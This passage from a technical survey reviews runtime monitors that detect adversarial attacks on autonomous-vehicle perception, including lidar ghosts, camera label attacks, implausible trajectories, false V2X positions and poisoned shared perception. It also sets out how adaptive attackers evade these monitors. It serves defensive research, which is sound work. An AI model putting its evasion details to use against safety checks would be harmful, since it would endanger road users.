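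| Dense (fake pedestrian) | 17 | 0.25 | 95.2% | 4.5% |
| Sparse | 9 | 0.75 | 85.4% | 9.3% |

Sparse points lie further apart, so the algorithm will group them only if it allows larger gaps and smaller clusters. This also makes it easier for stray points from real surfaces to form clusters. Since the kind of attack isn't known in advance, a car could run both settings side by side, but its false alarm rate would then be at least 9.3 percent.

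ADoPT mostly fails when the false points lie close to a real object, because the algorithm merges the two. Cho and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. That seems right for false points directly behind a stopped lorry, but it is less convincing when they lie beside a parked car, because they could make the car appear to stick out into the lane.

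The method also covers only objects injected into a single scan. If the monitor misses a ghost in one scan, the ghost's points become part of the history, and the next scan will appear to confirm it. *ADoPT* proposes deleting false points as soon as the monitor detects them, to keep them out of the history, but this helps only if the monitor detects the ghost the first time it appears.

Real objects can also lack a history, such as a child who steps out from behind a parked van. A monitor could use occlusion to tell such objects from ghosts, because the space behind the van was hidden in the previous scan. It could accept a new object that emerges from hidden space and raise an alarm over one that appears in space the beams had just crossed. This check would still accept a ghost placed at the edge of the van's shadow.

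### Comparing a track with its label

A camera doesn't measure distance directly, so camera monitors have relied more on how an object's box moves through the image. PercepGuard, the monitor that Man and colleagues tested with a screen on the back of a vehicle, receives the coordinates of the box's centre, its height and its width for each frame. A recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary with each new box, predicts the object's class from this sequence alone. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, the monitor raises an alarm. The network never receives the pixels, so a pattern that causes a detector error can affect the network only by changing the boxes.

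The sequences are informative because different road users move through the image differently. A car ahead tends to stay near the centre. A pedestrian on the pavement starts near the centre when far away and drifts towards the side as the ego vehicle approaches. In the American training videos, pedestrians drift more often to the right, and Man and colleagues advise against using the same network in Britain without further training.

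On real dashcam videos from the BDD100K dataset, PercepGuard falsely flagged 5 percent of correctly labelled objects. In tests where an attacker tried to get a car labelled as a person, its detection rate depended on what the attacker knew and could alter.

| Data and inputs | Attack | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Real video, boxes only | Attacker unaware of the monitor | 99.6–100% |
| Real video, boxes only | Adaptive, small patch | 98.74% |
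| Real video, boxes only | Adaptive, large patch | 85.67% |
| Simulation, boxes and speeds | Adaptive, large patch | 99.35% |
| Same | Speed sensor also falsified | 85.26% |
| Same | Speed sensor and lidar also falsified | 72.74% |

An adaptive attacker has to both fool the detector and reshape the bounding box, for example from wide to tall, so that it looks like a person's. A larger patch makes this easier. When Man and colleagues let a simulated projector alter more than half of the image, detection on real video fell to 42 percent.

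Adding the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed brought detection back above 99 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the real videos lacked these speeds and the test that included them ran in a simulator. The simulated data also had a higher false alarm rate, about 8 percent, which adding the speeds did not reduce. Most of the benefit disappeared when the attacker also falsified the speed sensor's readings, but falsifying the lidar data barely helped the attacker.

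The road tests were in a parking garage and on a campus street. People drove both vehicles, and the monitor analysed the recordings afterwards. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. If the tests were independent, that is compatible with a true detection rate between about 85 and 99 percent. Both misses happened at 2 miles per hour and involved ordinary pictures of people on the screen. The monitor caught every optimised pattern, including those designed to evade it, partly because physical noise made the boxes jump about more than in simulation. But the screen could fit only the small patch, which PercepGuard had also caught nearly every time in the digital tests.

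The road tests also provide little evidence about false alarms. The network in those tests had learned from simulated driving. When Man and colleagues applied a simulator-trained network to real BDD100K videos, it rejected 17 percent of correct labels, although that test did not include the speeds.

Detection delay is uncertain for a similar reason. PercepGuard needs about five frames, which its designers convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But their videos ran at five frames per second, so five frames covered nearly a second of movement. An object moves much less in 0.17 seconds, so the network might need more frames to recognise how it moves.

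### Combining several kinds of evidence

PercepGuard uses only an object's bounding box. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *PhySense* that a monitor should also use the object's size, its surface and its effect on the traffic around it, because an attacker would struggle to falsify all of these for long. Their monitor raises an alarm and also tries to recover the correct label.

PhySense first uses a neural network to turn each flat box into a three-dimensional one with eight corners, and takes the average of the corners as the object's position. It then calculates speed and acceleration from successive positions. With f frames per second and c(t) the position at time t along one axis, the acceleration is

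a(t) = f² [c(t) − 2c(t − 1/f) + c(t − 2/f)].

This formula is very sensitive to noise. At ten frames per second, an error of 10 centimetres in the middle position alone changes the result by 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. A simple limit on acceleration would therefore fire constantly. PhySense ignores vertical movement, where noise is large compared with the real motion, and passes the remaining values, along with position and size, to a learned model.

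It collects evidence of several kinds about what each object is:

- **Size.** The monitor looks up how often each class in its training data has the measured length, width and height, then uses Bayes' rule to turn these frequencies into class probabilities.
- **Texture.** It samples eight small regions of the object's surface, because metal and clothing produce different fine patterns.
- **Behaviour.** A recurrent network identifies actions such as turning or standing still. Hand-written physical rules then remove impossible answers, for example a turn without the sideways velocity that a turn requires.
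- **Interactions.** The monitor checks whether two objects are on course to reach the same point at nearly the same time, or are simply very close, and applies rules for situations such as a car yielding to a cyclist.

Interactions between road users can help a monitor detect a false label. If a car is mislabeled as a pedestrian, the driver behind it still matches its speed and keeps a distance, which drivers do not usually do behind a pedestrian.

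PhySense represents the scene as a graph, with a node for each object and an edge for each interaction. It then looks for the set of labels with the highest total score:

score = Σ over objects (attributes + w₁ × behaviour) + Σ over interacting pairs (w₂ × interaction).

The system learns the label-dependent weights w₁ and w₂ from data. The method, a conditional random field, lets evidence about one object influence the label of another. To save time, PhySense reuses labels that it and the detector agreed on in earlier frames, and concentrates on new or disputed objects.

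Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on 21,763 object sequences from the nuScenes driving dataset, 5,212 from KITTI and 26,854 from a simulator. It detected more than 99 percent of the attacks that had fooled the detector and recovered the right label in at least 98 percent. False alarm rates were about 5 percent on nuScenes and in simulation, and zero on KITTI. In many of the errors, PhySense confused cars with trucks, which would rarely change what the ego vehicle should do.

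They also removed one kind of evidence at a time and retrained the monitor.

| Evidence removed | Correct label recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Interactions | 88.6% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Size | 70.2% |

Size mattered most, which helps reduce detection delay because a monitor can estimate size from a single frame. However, much of the performance therefore depends on the network that converts two-dimensional boxes into three-dimensional ones, and an error there would also affect the speed and interaction tests.

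Yu and colleagues also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, using printed patterns, screens and a projector. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets, mainly because passing traffic sometimes hid the target. The screens and projector often failed in daylight, so the team tested them in the dark or indoors.

A first version of PhySense needed about 0.07 seconds per input, half of it to analyse texture. Running steps in parallel reduced this to 0.037 seconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels about a metre. The 0.037-second figure comes from a server with a powerful graphics card, and a car's computer also has to run other software. In simulation, the extra delay shifted the car's path by an average of less than 3 centimetres along each horizontal axis.

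PhySense withstood most adaptive attacks. Of the patterns designed to disrupt its texture and behaviour tests, 12 percent got past it at least once, as did 7 percent of those optimised against its final output. Parts of PhySense have no usable gradients, so the attackers had to search by trial and error, and Yu and colleagues accept that more computing time would probably produce better attacks.

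### Body parts and landmarks

Other monitors of the same period drew evidence from parts of the image that the detector does not use directly. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) addresses attacks on the tracker. These attacks can leave an object's label intact but attach it to the wrong movement. VOGUES uses pose estimation, which locates the parts of a body or object, to rebuild each object from its components. It then pairs these reconstructions with the reported objects and tracks. A second network checks that the components move consistently over time.

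VOGUES detected 96.78 percent of attacks on average, with a false alarm rate of 3.29 percent. Adaptive attackers needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier tracking attacks. The advantage depends on the pose estimator and the detector failing in different ways. The design is meant to ensure this, but it cannot guarantee it against every attack.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the residual tests for a vehicle's own sensors. It picks out distinctive points in successive camera images and calculates their 3D positions. It then uses the car's reported motion to predict where each point should appear in the next image. The residual is the average distance between the predicted and observed points.

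For example, suppose a false GPS signal tells the car that it has moved half a metre sideways. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a building corner 20 metres ahead should shift by

1,000 × 0.5 / 20 = 25 pixels.

If the corner does not move in the image, the reported movement is wrong. A corner 100 metres away would shift by only 5 pixels, so nearby points make the test more sensitive.

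Xu and colleagues use this method to detect five kinds of conflict. The car's reported position may jump suddenly or drift gradually away from what the camera shows. An object may appear or vanish in the perception output while the image itself stays the same, or its label may not fit its appearance. A false detection may also flicker because the attack works only from certain distances and angles. They report that PhyScout detected all the attacks they tried in less than 100 milliseconds on a single ordinary processor.

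Repeated patterns can cause errors in point matching, however. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that stripes and similar patterns make stereo cameras, which estimate depth from two side-by-side images, misjudge distance, because the software can match the wrong points when the stripes look alike. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, notes that this can happen without an attacker, for example at a fence. PhyScout matches points across time instead of between two cameras, but a long fence would presumably cause similar errors. The Florida team's remedy for conventional depth software is to recognise repeated patterns and stop the software from choosing a wrong match.

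### How the camera tests held up in later comparisons

Research groups have not reproduced each other's published error rates well. When Yu and colleagues ran PercepGuard on their own data, it still detected 95.9 percent of attacks, but its false alarm rate was 23.3 percent, compared with the published 5 percent. It often misclassified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles. One reason was that attacks failed in some frames, which left gaps in the track. The object then seemed to jump forward, and PercepGuard classified it as something faster.

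Two years later, PhySense also fell short of its reported performance. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* gives it a correction rate of 86.5 percent on nuScenes, compared with the 98 percent that PhySense's designers reported. The rate was 72.8 percent for small projected patterns. The studies used different detectors and attack patterns, so both results could be right. A team choosing a monitor would do well to test it with the team's own cameras and detector before relying on any of these numbers.

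The newer network corrected 92.1 percent of labels in the same comparison and took 19 milliseconds instead of 42. It compares the class probabilities suggested by appearance, P, with those suggested by motion, Q, through the score

E = Σ (P − Q) ln(P / Q),

summed over all classes. Suppose appearance gives a 90 percent chance of a car and 10 percent of a pedestrian, while motion gives 80 and 20. The score is then about 0.08, well below the alarm threshold of 0.2. If appearance gives 70 percent for a pedestrian and 30 for a car, and motion gives the reverse, the score is about 0.68. Typical attacks in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.9.

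The method differs from PercepGuard in that its network analyses jitter in an object's bounding box separately from the box's smooth movement. An attack causes jitter when it works in some frames and fails in others. The network missed many more attacks without the jitter component, and it raised many more false alarms when the smooth component was removed instead.

An attacker who knows this can try to steady the box, but that tends to weaken the attack on the detector. The strongest adaptive attack still reduced correct labels to 72.4 percent. Sharp braking by a real vehicle can also push the score briefly over the threshold. The score falls again within a few frames, whereas an attack keeps it high, so a test that tracks the score across frames could separate the two, though with a longer delay.

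The network can also work with detectors it was not trained with, and it still corrected more than 71 percent of labels in those cases. Unlike PercepGuard, it needs access to the detector's internal features. Its inputs also include tracks and three-dimensional boxes, which may be of poor quality. The network had more difficulty with bicycles and pedestrians than with buses and trucks, because their normal movement is less regular.

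These camera monitors work well against false labels on tracked objects whose real movement does not match the label. Muller, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the general approach "a universal defense" in the subtitle of *Spatiotemporal Consistency*, but the results support only this narrower claim.

### Writing the rules in temporal logic

Neural networks learn what is normal from examples, but an engineer can state some expectations directly. For instance, an object in the middle of the camera's view should not appear or vanish from one frame to the next. Temporal logic makes such rules precise enough for a program to check. It adds terms such as "previous", "next", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic.

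Older temporal logics suit a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle. Perception output is more awkward because the number of objects changes from frame to frame. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, use a logic that can refer to every object in a frame, its label, the detector's confidence in it, and the area of its box. One of their rules reads, in simplified form:

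for every object a in the current frame,
if confidence(a) > 0.8 and a is away from the image edges,
then a was in the previous frame with confidence > 0.7.

The condition about the edges prevents false alarms when objects enter the view normally. As written, the rule catches an object that appears suddenly. Replacing "was in the previous frame" with "will be in the next frame" catches one that vanishes, but the monitor must then wait one frame to decide. PerceMon handles both cases by keeping a queue of frames just long enough to check its rules.

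Another rule requires an object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30 percent. A box 100 pixels wide that moves straight sideways may shift by up to 70 pixels between frames. The right limit depends on the frame rate and on how close objects come, since a cyclist passing near the camera crosses the image quickly.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran PerceMon in a driving simulator with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping out. Checking the first rule took 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and 540 microseconds with ten. Even the longer time is negligible compared with the time a neural network takes, but checking time can grow exponentially with the number of objects a rule compares with one another. The experiments measured only computing time, not detection or false alarm rates.

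False alarms could be a serious problem with rules this simple. When a lorry passes in front of a pedestrian, the pedestrian vanishes from the middle of the view and reappears a second later. Both events break a rule, although nothing is wrong. An engineer could add an exception for objects that something nearer has just covered, but the monitor would then need reliable distances. The rules also depend on the tracker. If it gives the same pedestrian a new identity, the monitor will report that one object vanished and another appeared, although the actual error is in the tracking.

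### Rules about learned representations

Every term in such a rule has to correspond to something the system measures. "Away from the image edges" is easy, while "the gripper is holding the object" needs another detector, which can fail in its own way. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* proposes to define such terms by example. An encoder, a neural network that already exists for other purposes, turns each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to receive similar embeddings. The engineer supplies reference images of the condition. The condition counts as true when

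min d(z, z_ref) ≤ ε,

where z is the embedding of the current image, z_ref that of a reference image, d the distance between them and ε a threshold. Temporal operators then combine these conditions into rules about order and duration.

In one example, the rule requires the object to remain ungrasped, and the alarm threshold ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest reference image is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth frame, where the distance exceeds the threshold and the gripper has closed on the object. The steady rise beforehand could also serve as an early warning.

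Choosing ε means trading misses against false alarms. In a simulated navigation task, a threshold that balanced these errors recognised 83 percent of the moments when the robot had reached its goal, and 87 percent of its positive answers were right. A threshold set with a statistical method that limits misses recognised 93 percent of those moments, but 79 percent of its positive answers were right.

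The method has worked on robot arms too. On real recordings of manipulation tasks, it matched human-defined phases in 94 percent of frames, compared with 57 percent for a small vision-language model that answered questions about the same images. It put the phases in the right order in four of five recordings. The tests did not include driving. Results were much weaker on one simulated sorting task, with an F1 score of 0.593 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

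A more basic limitation for checking physical consistency is that the distance between two embeddings has no units, so an engineer cannot use it to state that a pedestrian stays below 12 metres per second or that a car blocks laser beams. The engineer can use it to state that a scene resembles a chosen one, but this depends on the encoder giving different situations separate embeddings. In the recording where the order came out wrong, the encoder had given overlapping embeddings to different phases of the task.

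## Testing other road users' trajectories and position messages

A monitor can reject some tracks without knowing what the object looks like. Cars, lorries and motorcycles can all accelerate, brake and turn only as hard as their tyres grip the road, so their total acceleration cannot exceed about

a_max = μg,

where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For ordinary tyres on dry asphalt, μ is roughly 0.9, which gives a limit of 8.8 metres per second squared. On ice, the limit may be a tenth of g.

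Braking and cornering share this grip. If a_x is the acceleration along the vehicle's path and a_y the acceleration across it, then √(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared on dry asphalt therefore has about 6.4 left for cornering. The sideways part depends on the speed v and the curvature κ, which is the inverse of the turning radius R:

a_y = v²κ = v²/R.

Suppose the perception system tracks a car going around a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 20 metres per second. The car would need a lateral acceleration of 20²/20 = 20 metres per second squared, about twice g. Ordinary tyres can't provide that, and on dry asphalt the car would start to slide at about 13 metres per second. Either the measured trajectory is wrong or the object is unusual, such as a racing car whose wings press it onto the road.

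At low speed, a car's steering sets a tighter limit on its turns than tyre grip does. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), who study attacks on trajectory prediction, cap the curvature of a car's path at 0.2 per metre, a minimum turning radius of 5 metres. The monitor rarely has an accurate value of μ for the road ahead. If it uses the value for dry asphalt, it will pass some tracks that are impossible on ice, but a lower value would cause false alarms when the road has more grip than assumed.

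### Why a direct check fails

Perception usually reports positions, and the monitor has to calculate accelerations from them. The formula in PhySense does this by giving three successive positions the weights 1, −2 and 1 and dividing by the square of the time between them, Δt. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the squared weights add up to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and the standard deviation of the calculated acceleration is

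σ_a = √6 σ / Δt².

With position errors of 0.1 metres and ten positions per second, σ_a is 24.5 metres per second squared, nearly three times the friction limit. A car driving straight at constant speed would appear to break the limit along a given axis in about 72 percent of frames.

Spacing the positions further apart reduces the error in the calculated acceleration, which falls with the square of the interval. At one-second intervals, the error is only about 0.25 metres per second squared, and the impossible bend would still stand out at about 18 metres per second squared. But the three positions then span two seconds, during which the car covers 40 metres, and a half-second swerve could largely disappear from the calculation.

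The monitor can estimate acceleration better by fitting a parabola to all 11 positions recorded over one second and taking its second derivative. The Savitzky–Golay filter, which Schumann and colleagues used to smooth noisy recordings, does this kind of fit in a moving window.

| Method | Time spanned | Error in acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Three positions, 0.1 s apart | 0.2 s | 24.5 |
| Three positions, 0.5 s apart | 1 s | 1.0 |
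| Parabola fitted to 11 positions | 1 s | 0.7 |
| Three positions, 1 s apart | 2 s | 0.25 |

These figures assume independent errors. In practice, a tracker's errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so the initial error would be smaller and smoothing would remove less of it.

### Fitting a vehicle model

Smoothing still treats the object as a point that can move in any direction. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, instead fit the bicycle model that SAVIOR uses for the vehicle's own sensors. They point out that the nuScenes driving dataset contains accelerations above 20 metres per second squared, while a top sports car manages about 10. They warn that accelerations calculated from its positions are unreliable because the positions are half a second apart. Ordinary noise of 0.1 metres would add only about 1 metre per second squared at that spacing, so the extreme values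 presumably come from larger errors, and an error of 2.5 metres in a single position would be enough.

Their method first fills the gaps between the reported positions with straight lines and estimates the acceleration and curvature at each step. It then adjusts these two control inputs until the model's path passes close to the reported positions. The quantity to minimise is

(mean squared distance from the reported positions) + (penalty for accelerations and curvatures outside a vehicle's range).

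Cao and colleagues developed this fit to generate realistic attacks, but a monitor could use it as a test. If the best feasible path misses the reported positions by much more than the measurement error, no ordinary vehicle could have followed them. On the impossible bend, a car that started in the same place and direction but was limited to an acceleration of 8.8 metres per second squared would be more than 5 metres off the reported path after one second.

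The fit needs special handling at low speed and in reverse. Curvature is the change in heading divided by the distance travelled, so a parked car whose reported position jitters by a few centimetres can appear to spin on the spot. The monitor should therefore ignore curvature below a minimum speed. A car that stops and backs up can appear to turn through 180 degrees instantly. Schumann and colleagues avoid this error by recording the direction of travel and treating reversing as negative speed.

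### Trajectories designed to mislead

A driver can also move in a way that misleads another car's trajectory predictor. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a normal recorded trajectory and shift its positions by up to 1 metre to make the prediction as wrong as possible. In one simulated case, a car drove alongside the autonomous vehicle and stayed in its lane, but small changes to its path caused the model to predict a lane change. The autonomous vehicle's planner then braked at 12 metres per second squared, harder than ordinary tyres allow. Across three prediction models and three datasets, 62 percent of the attacks shifted the prediction by more than half a lane width on average.

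The acceleration in the altered trajectories kept changing, so Zhang and colleagues proposed calculating its variance over each track and raising an alarm above a threshold. Steady braking, however hard, has a variance of zero and raises no alarm, while acceleration that alternates between +2 and −2 metres per second squared has a variance of 4. The test did better than a support vector machine (a standard learned classifier) that used the size and direction of the acceleration.

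The threshold test caught 88 percent of the attacks but also flagged 27 percent of normal trajectories. With 20 ordinary vehicles in view, it would flag about five. Zhang and colleagues explain that some normal trajectories have the same pattern as attacked ones, so changing the threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. They limited the harm from false alarms by only smoothing the flagged trajectories before prediction. This reduced the prediction error under attack by 12 percent and increased it in normal traffic by 6 percent. Smoothing every trajectory reduced the error under attack by 13 percent but increased it in normal traffic by 28 percent.

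Many of the trajectories that researchers use in such tests could not occur on a road. Schumann and colleagues applied two established attack methods, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, to 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator. With both methods, the altered trajectories had average accelerations above 30 metres per second squared and average curvatures of at least 20 per metre, which means a turning radius of 5 centimetres or less. Schumann and colleagues note that simple filters would catch them. The method of Zhang and colleagues imposes limits but takes them from the dataset, which in this case included several collisions with extreme accelerations. On nuScenes, Cao and colleagues found that 9 to 14 percent of the trajectories from Zhang and colleagues' method broke their curvature limit in the standard comparison.

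A detector can therefore score well by catching movements that no attacker could perform. It is unclear how much this contributed to the 88 percent, because Zhang and colleagues measured that figure on a different dataset with different limits.

### Feasible deception and real crashes

Attacks that respect the limits are weaker, but they still work. Cao and colleagues changed the control inputs of their vehicle model instead of the positions, and none of the resulting trajectories broke the limits. One predictor's average error still rose from 1.83 to 3.39 metres. When they connected the predictor to a simple planner that revised its plan every half second, the attacks caused collisions in 12 of 150 simulated scenes.

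Schumann and colleagues also designed an attack that hides a coming collision. The attack changed the turning car's past positions by at most 5 to 7 centimetres on average, less than the measurement noise in the earlier example, and the car's average acceleration stayed below 1 metre per second squared. In 72 percent of cases, the car's altered path led to a collision that the predictor failed to predict with impact 1.2 seconds away or less.

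No physical check can catch this, because the car really is where perception places it and really moves that way. Friction limits what a vehicle can do, but a monitor can't infer from it what the driver intends to do next. The error is in the prediction, so the predictor has to be fixed, for example by including such trajectories in its training. Cao and colleagues report that this made their model 54 percent more robust.

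Real crashes cause the opposite problem, because genuine motion can look impossible. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second hits a stationary lorry and stops in a tenth of a second, its average deceleration is 150 metres per second squared. The friction limit does not apply because the lorry, not the road, is stopping the car. A skidding car usually stays within the friction limit, but it may slide sideways or spin, which the bicycle model does not allow. An impossible track is good evidence that something is unusual but weak evidence that the road is clear, so a monitor that discarded every such track could remove a crashing car from the scene just as the ego vehicle needed to avoid it.

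### Checking the positions that vehicles broadcast

Some vehicles also announce their position and speed by radio, using vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. These messages can warn a car about a vehicle hidden behind a building, but they also let an attacker report a false position without tampering with anyone's sensors. The sender signs each message with a digital certificate. The signature proves that a certified sender produced the message and that nobody has altered it, but the reported position can still be false if the car has a broken GPS receiver or a dishonest owner.

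Receivers can test the content with simple checks. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, compared four of them:

- The range check rejects a claimed position that is further away than the radio should reach.
- The sudden-appearance check rejects an unknown sender that first appears close by, since vehicles normally approach from a distance.
- The speed check compares the claimed speed with the distance between two claimed positions, divided by the time between them.
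- The minimum-distance check rejects a sender that has hardly moved.

The VeReMi dataset, created for the comparison, contains 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each 100 seconds long. They cover five ways of falsifying a position, three traffic densities and three proportions of attackers, with five repetitions of each combination. The results differed widely by attack.

| Claimed position | Range check | Speed check | Minimum-distance check |
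|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed point | Good | Poor | Good |
| True position plus a fixed offset | Weak | Fails | Fails |
| Random point in the area | Good | Good | Fails |
| True position plus a random offset | Weak | Good | Fails |
| Normal at first, then frozen | Weak | Fairly good | Good |

The fixed offset was the hardest to detect. The attacker adds the same vector, d, to every position and so claims to be about 290 metres from the true location. In the speed check the offset cancels out,

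(p₂ + d) − (p₁ + d) = p₂ − p₁,

so the claimed movement matches the claimed speed exactly. To catch this attack, the receiver needs outside evidence, such as a map that shows a building at the claimed position or a camera that shows an empty road.

The range check's misses were concentrated among vehicles near the false position, because that position was well within their radio range. This weakness is more troubling, since those vehicles are also the most likely to brake or swerve for a car that isn't there.

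The speed check caused false alarms when honest cars braked for traffic lights. The cars in VeReMi send one message per second. If a car slows steadily from 15 to 10 metres per second between messages, it covers 12.5 metres, so the check calculates a speed of 12.5 metres per second. This differs from the newly claimed speed by 2.5 metres per second, the strictest threshold that van der Heijden and colleagues tried. Comparing the calculated speed with the average of the old and new claimed speeds would remove the difference under steady braking. Sending ten messages per second would reduce the difference to 0.25 metres per second, but position errors of 0.1 metres would then add an error of about 1.4 metres per second to the calculated speed. The acceleration test has the same conflict between delay and noise.

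The sudden-appearance check never outperformed the others, and most of its alarms were false. It might have performed better on invented vehicles, but the dataset contained none. Van der Heijden and colleagues concluded that the range and speed checks complement each other and that combining checks is the most promising approach.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) still uses VeReMi, testing a learned detector against false positions, false speeds and delayed messages. The values in a delayed message, like those in a delayed GPS reading, are correct but out of date. If the sender also shifts the timestamps, the sequence is consistent with itself. Like the fixed offset, it would pass any check that only compares a sender's messages with one another.

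Results on VeReMi are also limited evidence. The original dataset includes only one kind of attack per simulation, and the messages are recorded in advance, so a detector's alarm cannot change what any vehicle does next.

### Local filtering and reports to an authority

When a message looks suspect, the receiver must decide within a fraction of a second whether to use it. Separately, the receiver can report the sender, so that an authority can withdraw the sender's certificate and other vehicles stop accepting the sender's messages.

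The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) publishes the current European standard for these reports. Its *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) sorts the checks into five classes by what they compare a message with, and specifies the evidence each report must contain.

| Class | The message conflicts with | Evidence beyond that message |
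|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plausible values | None |
| 2 | Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | At least one of those messages |
| 3 | Local knowledge, such as a map | Possibly the map data |
| 4 | The receiver's own sensors | Possibly the sensor readings |
| 5 | Other senders, or other types of message | At least one of those messages |

The speed check belongs to class 2, and an overlap check, which looks for two vehicles that claim to be in the same place, belongs to class 5. Two vehicles cannot occupy the same space, but ordinary GPS errors can make two cars in a queue appear to overlap. ETSI remarks that a real conflict would probably last for several messages, so waiting for more messages should reduce false alarms. An overlap also doesn't show which sender is wrong, so the report includes messages from both.

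The reporting vehicle signs and encrypts the report and sends it to a Misbehaviour Authority, which analyses reports from many vehicles and decides on a response, such as revoking a certificate. The evidence includes the original signed messages, so the authority can confirm that the accused vehicle sent them and repeat the check. This works well for classes 1, 2 and 5, where the messages themselves show the conflict. In class 4, the evidence also includes the reporting vehicle's own sensor readings. That vehicle's signature proves where the readings came from, but the authority still has to judge whether they are right, presumably by comparing reports from several vehicles.

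ETSI defines misbehaviour to include accidental faults, so a report is not an accusation of fraud. To protect drivers' privacy, vehicles use temporary certificates, and the standard requires that the authority be unable to link these to the long-term identity of either the reported or the reporting vehicle.

Reporting offers no immediate protection. A vehicle may have to store its reports until it reaches a charging station, a home Wi-Fi network or a workshop, and it does not wait for the authority's decision. The standard does not cover the vehicle's immediate reaction, so each manufacturer has to decide when to ignore a suspicious message.

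### Shared perception

Vehicles can also share what their sensors detect, including objects that have no radio. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining the detections of nearby cars and roadside sensors into a common model of the scene. A monitor would compare each car's perception with this model to find missed objects and ghosts. The paper describes a concept and does not measure its performance. Where to run the monitor is unresolved. Roadside computers would keep it independent of the car, but they receive less information about the car's internal state and may respond too slowly.

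The accuracy of the common model depends on the data that participants share. Some systems share detected objects or complete lidar scans, which an attacker can fabricate. Others share feature maps, the intermediate output of a neural network, which need less bandwidth than raw data. The receiving car merges these maps with its own before it detects objects, so a malicious participant can alter what the car detects with small changes that have no obvious physical meaning.

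Earlier defences compare what the ego vehicle detects alone with what it detects after adding another participant's data, and treat a large disagreement as a sign of an attack. But sharing is meant to reveal objects that the ego vehicle cannot see, so some disagreement is normal. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GCP*, designed an attack that exploits this. The attacker works out where the ego vehicle's view is poor and concentrates false detections there.

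Their defence, GCP, combines a spatial and a temporal check. The spatial check pairs the ego vehicle's own detections with those from the merged data and adds up the differences. It weights differences more heavily where the ego vehicle sees well, so new objects in its blind areas add little to the total.

The temporal check then traces the uncertain objects, including those that appear only in the merged data, back through the previous five frames. A neural network trained on normal traffic compresses each object's sequence of boxes and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is small for normal movement and large for a false object that jumps about. An object with no matching history adds a fixed penalty. If the ego vehicle has discarded some earlier frames as malicious, a Kalman filter fills short gaps.

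GCP adds the two results into one score for each participant and compares it with scores from normal traffic:

p = (1 + number of normal scores at least as high) / (1 + number of normal scores).

If a participant scores higher than all of 199 normal examples, p is 1/200, or 0.005. GCP then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of honest participants among those it flags. With five participants and a target of 5 percent, it sorts the p-values and compares them in order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the values are 0.005, 0.015, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, it flags the first two. In general, the procedure guarantees the 5 percent limit only if the scores are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, although Tao and colleagues state that the limit holds under any dependence. For arbitrary dependence among five participants, the guaranteed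 limit is about 11 percent, which matters if attackers coordinate.

The team tested GCP on a simulated dataset with five vehicles and one roadside unit, two of which were malicious. The table gives the average precision of the ego vehicle's object detection under a conventional attack and under the new one. ROBOSAC and MADE are earlier defences that examine one frame at a time.

| Defence | Conventional attack | Blind-area attack |
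|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7 | 54.8 |
| ROBOSAC | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| MADE | 77.1 | 64.0 |
| GCP, spatial check only | 77.2 | 69.2 |
| GCP, temporal check only | 70.2 | 66.0 |
| GCP, both checks | 77.5 | 76.6 |

Without any attack, shared perception scored 80.5 and the ego vehicle alone scored 64.1. Under either attack, an undefended car scored lower than if it had ignored the other vehicles. Under the blind-area attack, MADE only restored the score to about that of the ego vehicle alone, while GCP preserved most of the benefit of sharing but needed both of its checks to do so. Against the conventional attack, GCP's advantage over MADE was negligible.

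With three malicious participants and more frequent attacks, GCP's score fell to 70.2, still higher than the ego vehicle scored alone. GCP processed 30 to 48 frames per second on a server with powerful graphics cards. Tao and colleagues measured the quality of the final detections but did not report how often GCP excluded an honest participant. Their attack optimises each frame separately, so an attacker who made the false object move plausibly from frame to frame might get past the temporal check more often.

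## Working out which component is wrong

When a camera reports a car 40 metres ahead and a lidar reports an open road, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. To do better than guess, a monitor needs more evidence, such as a reading from a third sensor or a record of how often each component fails.

### Voting and common causes

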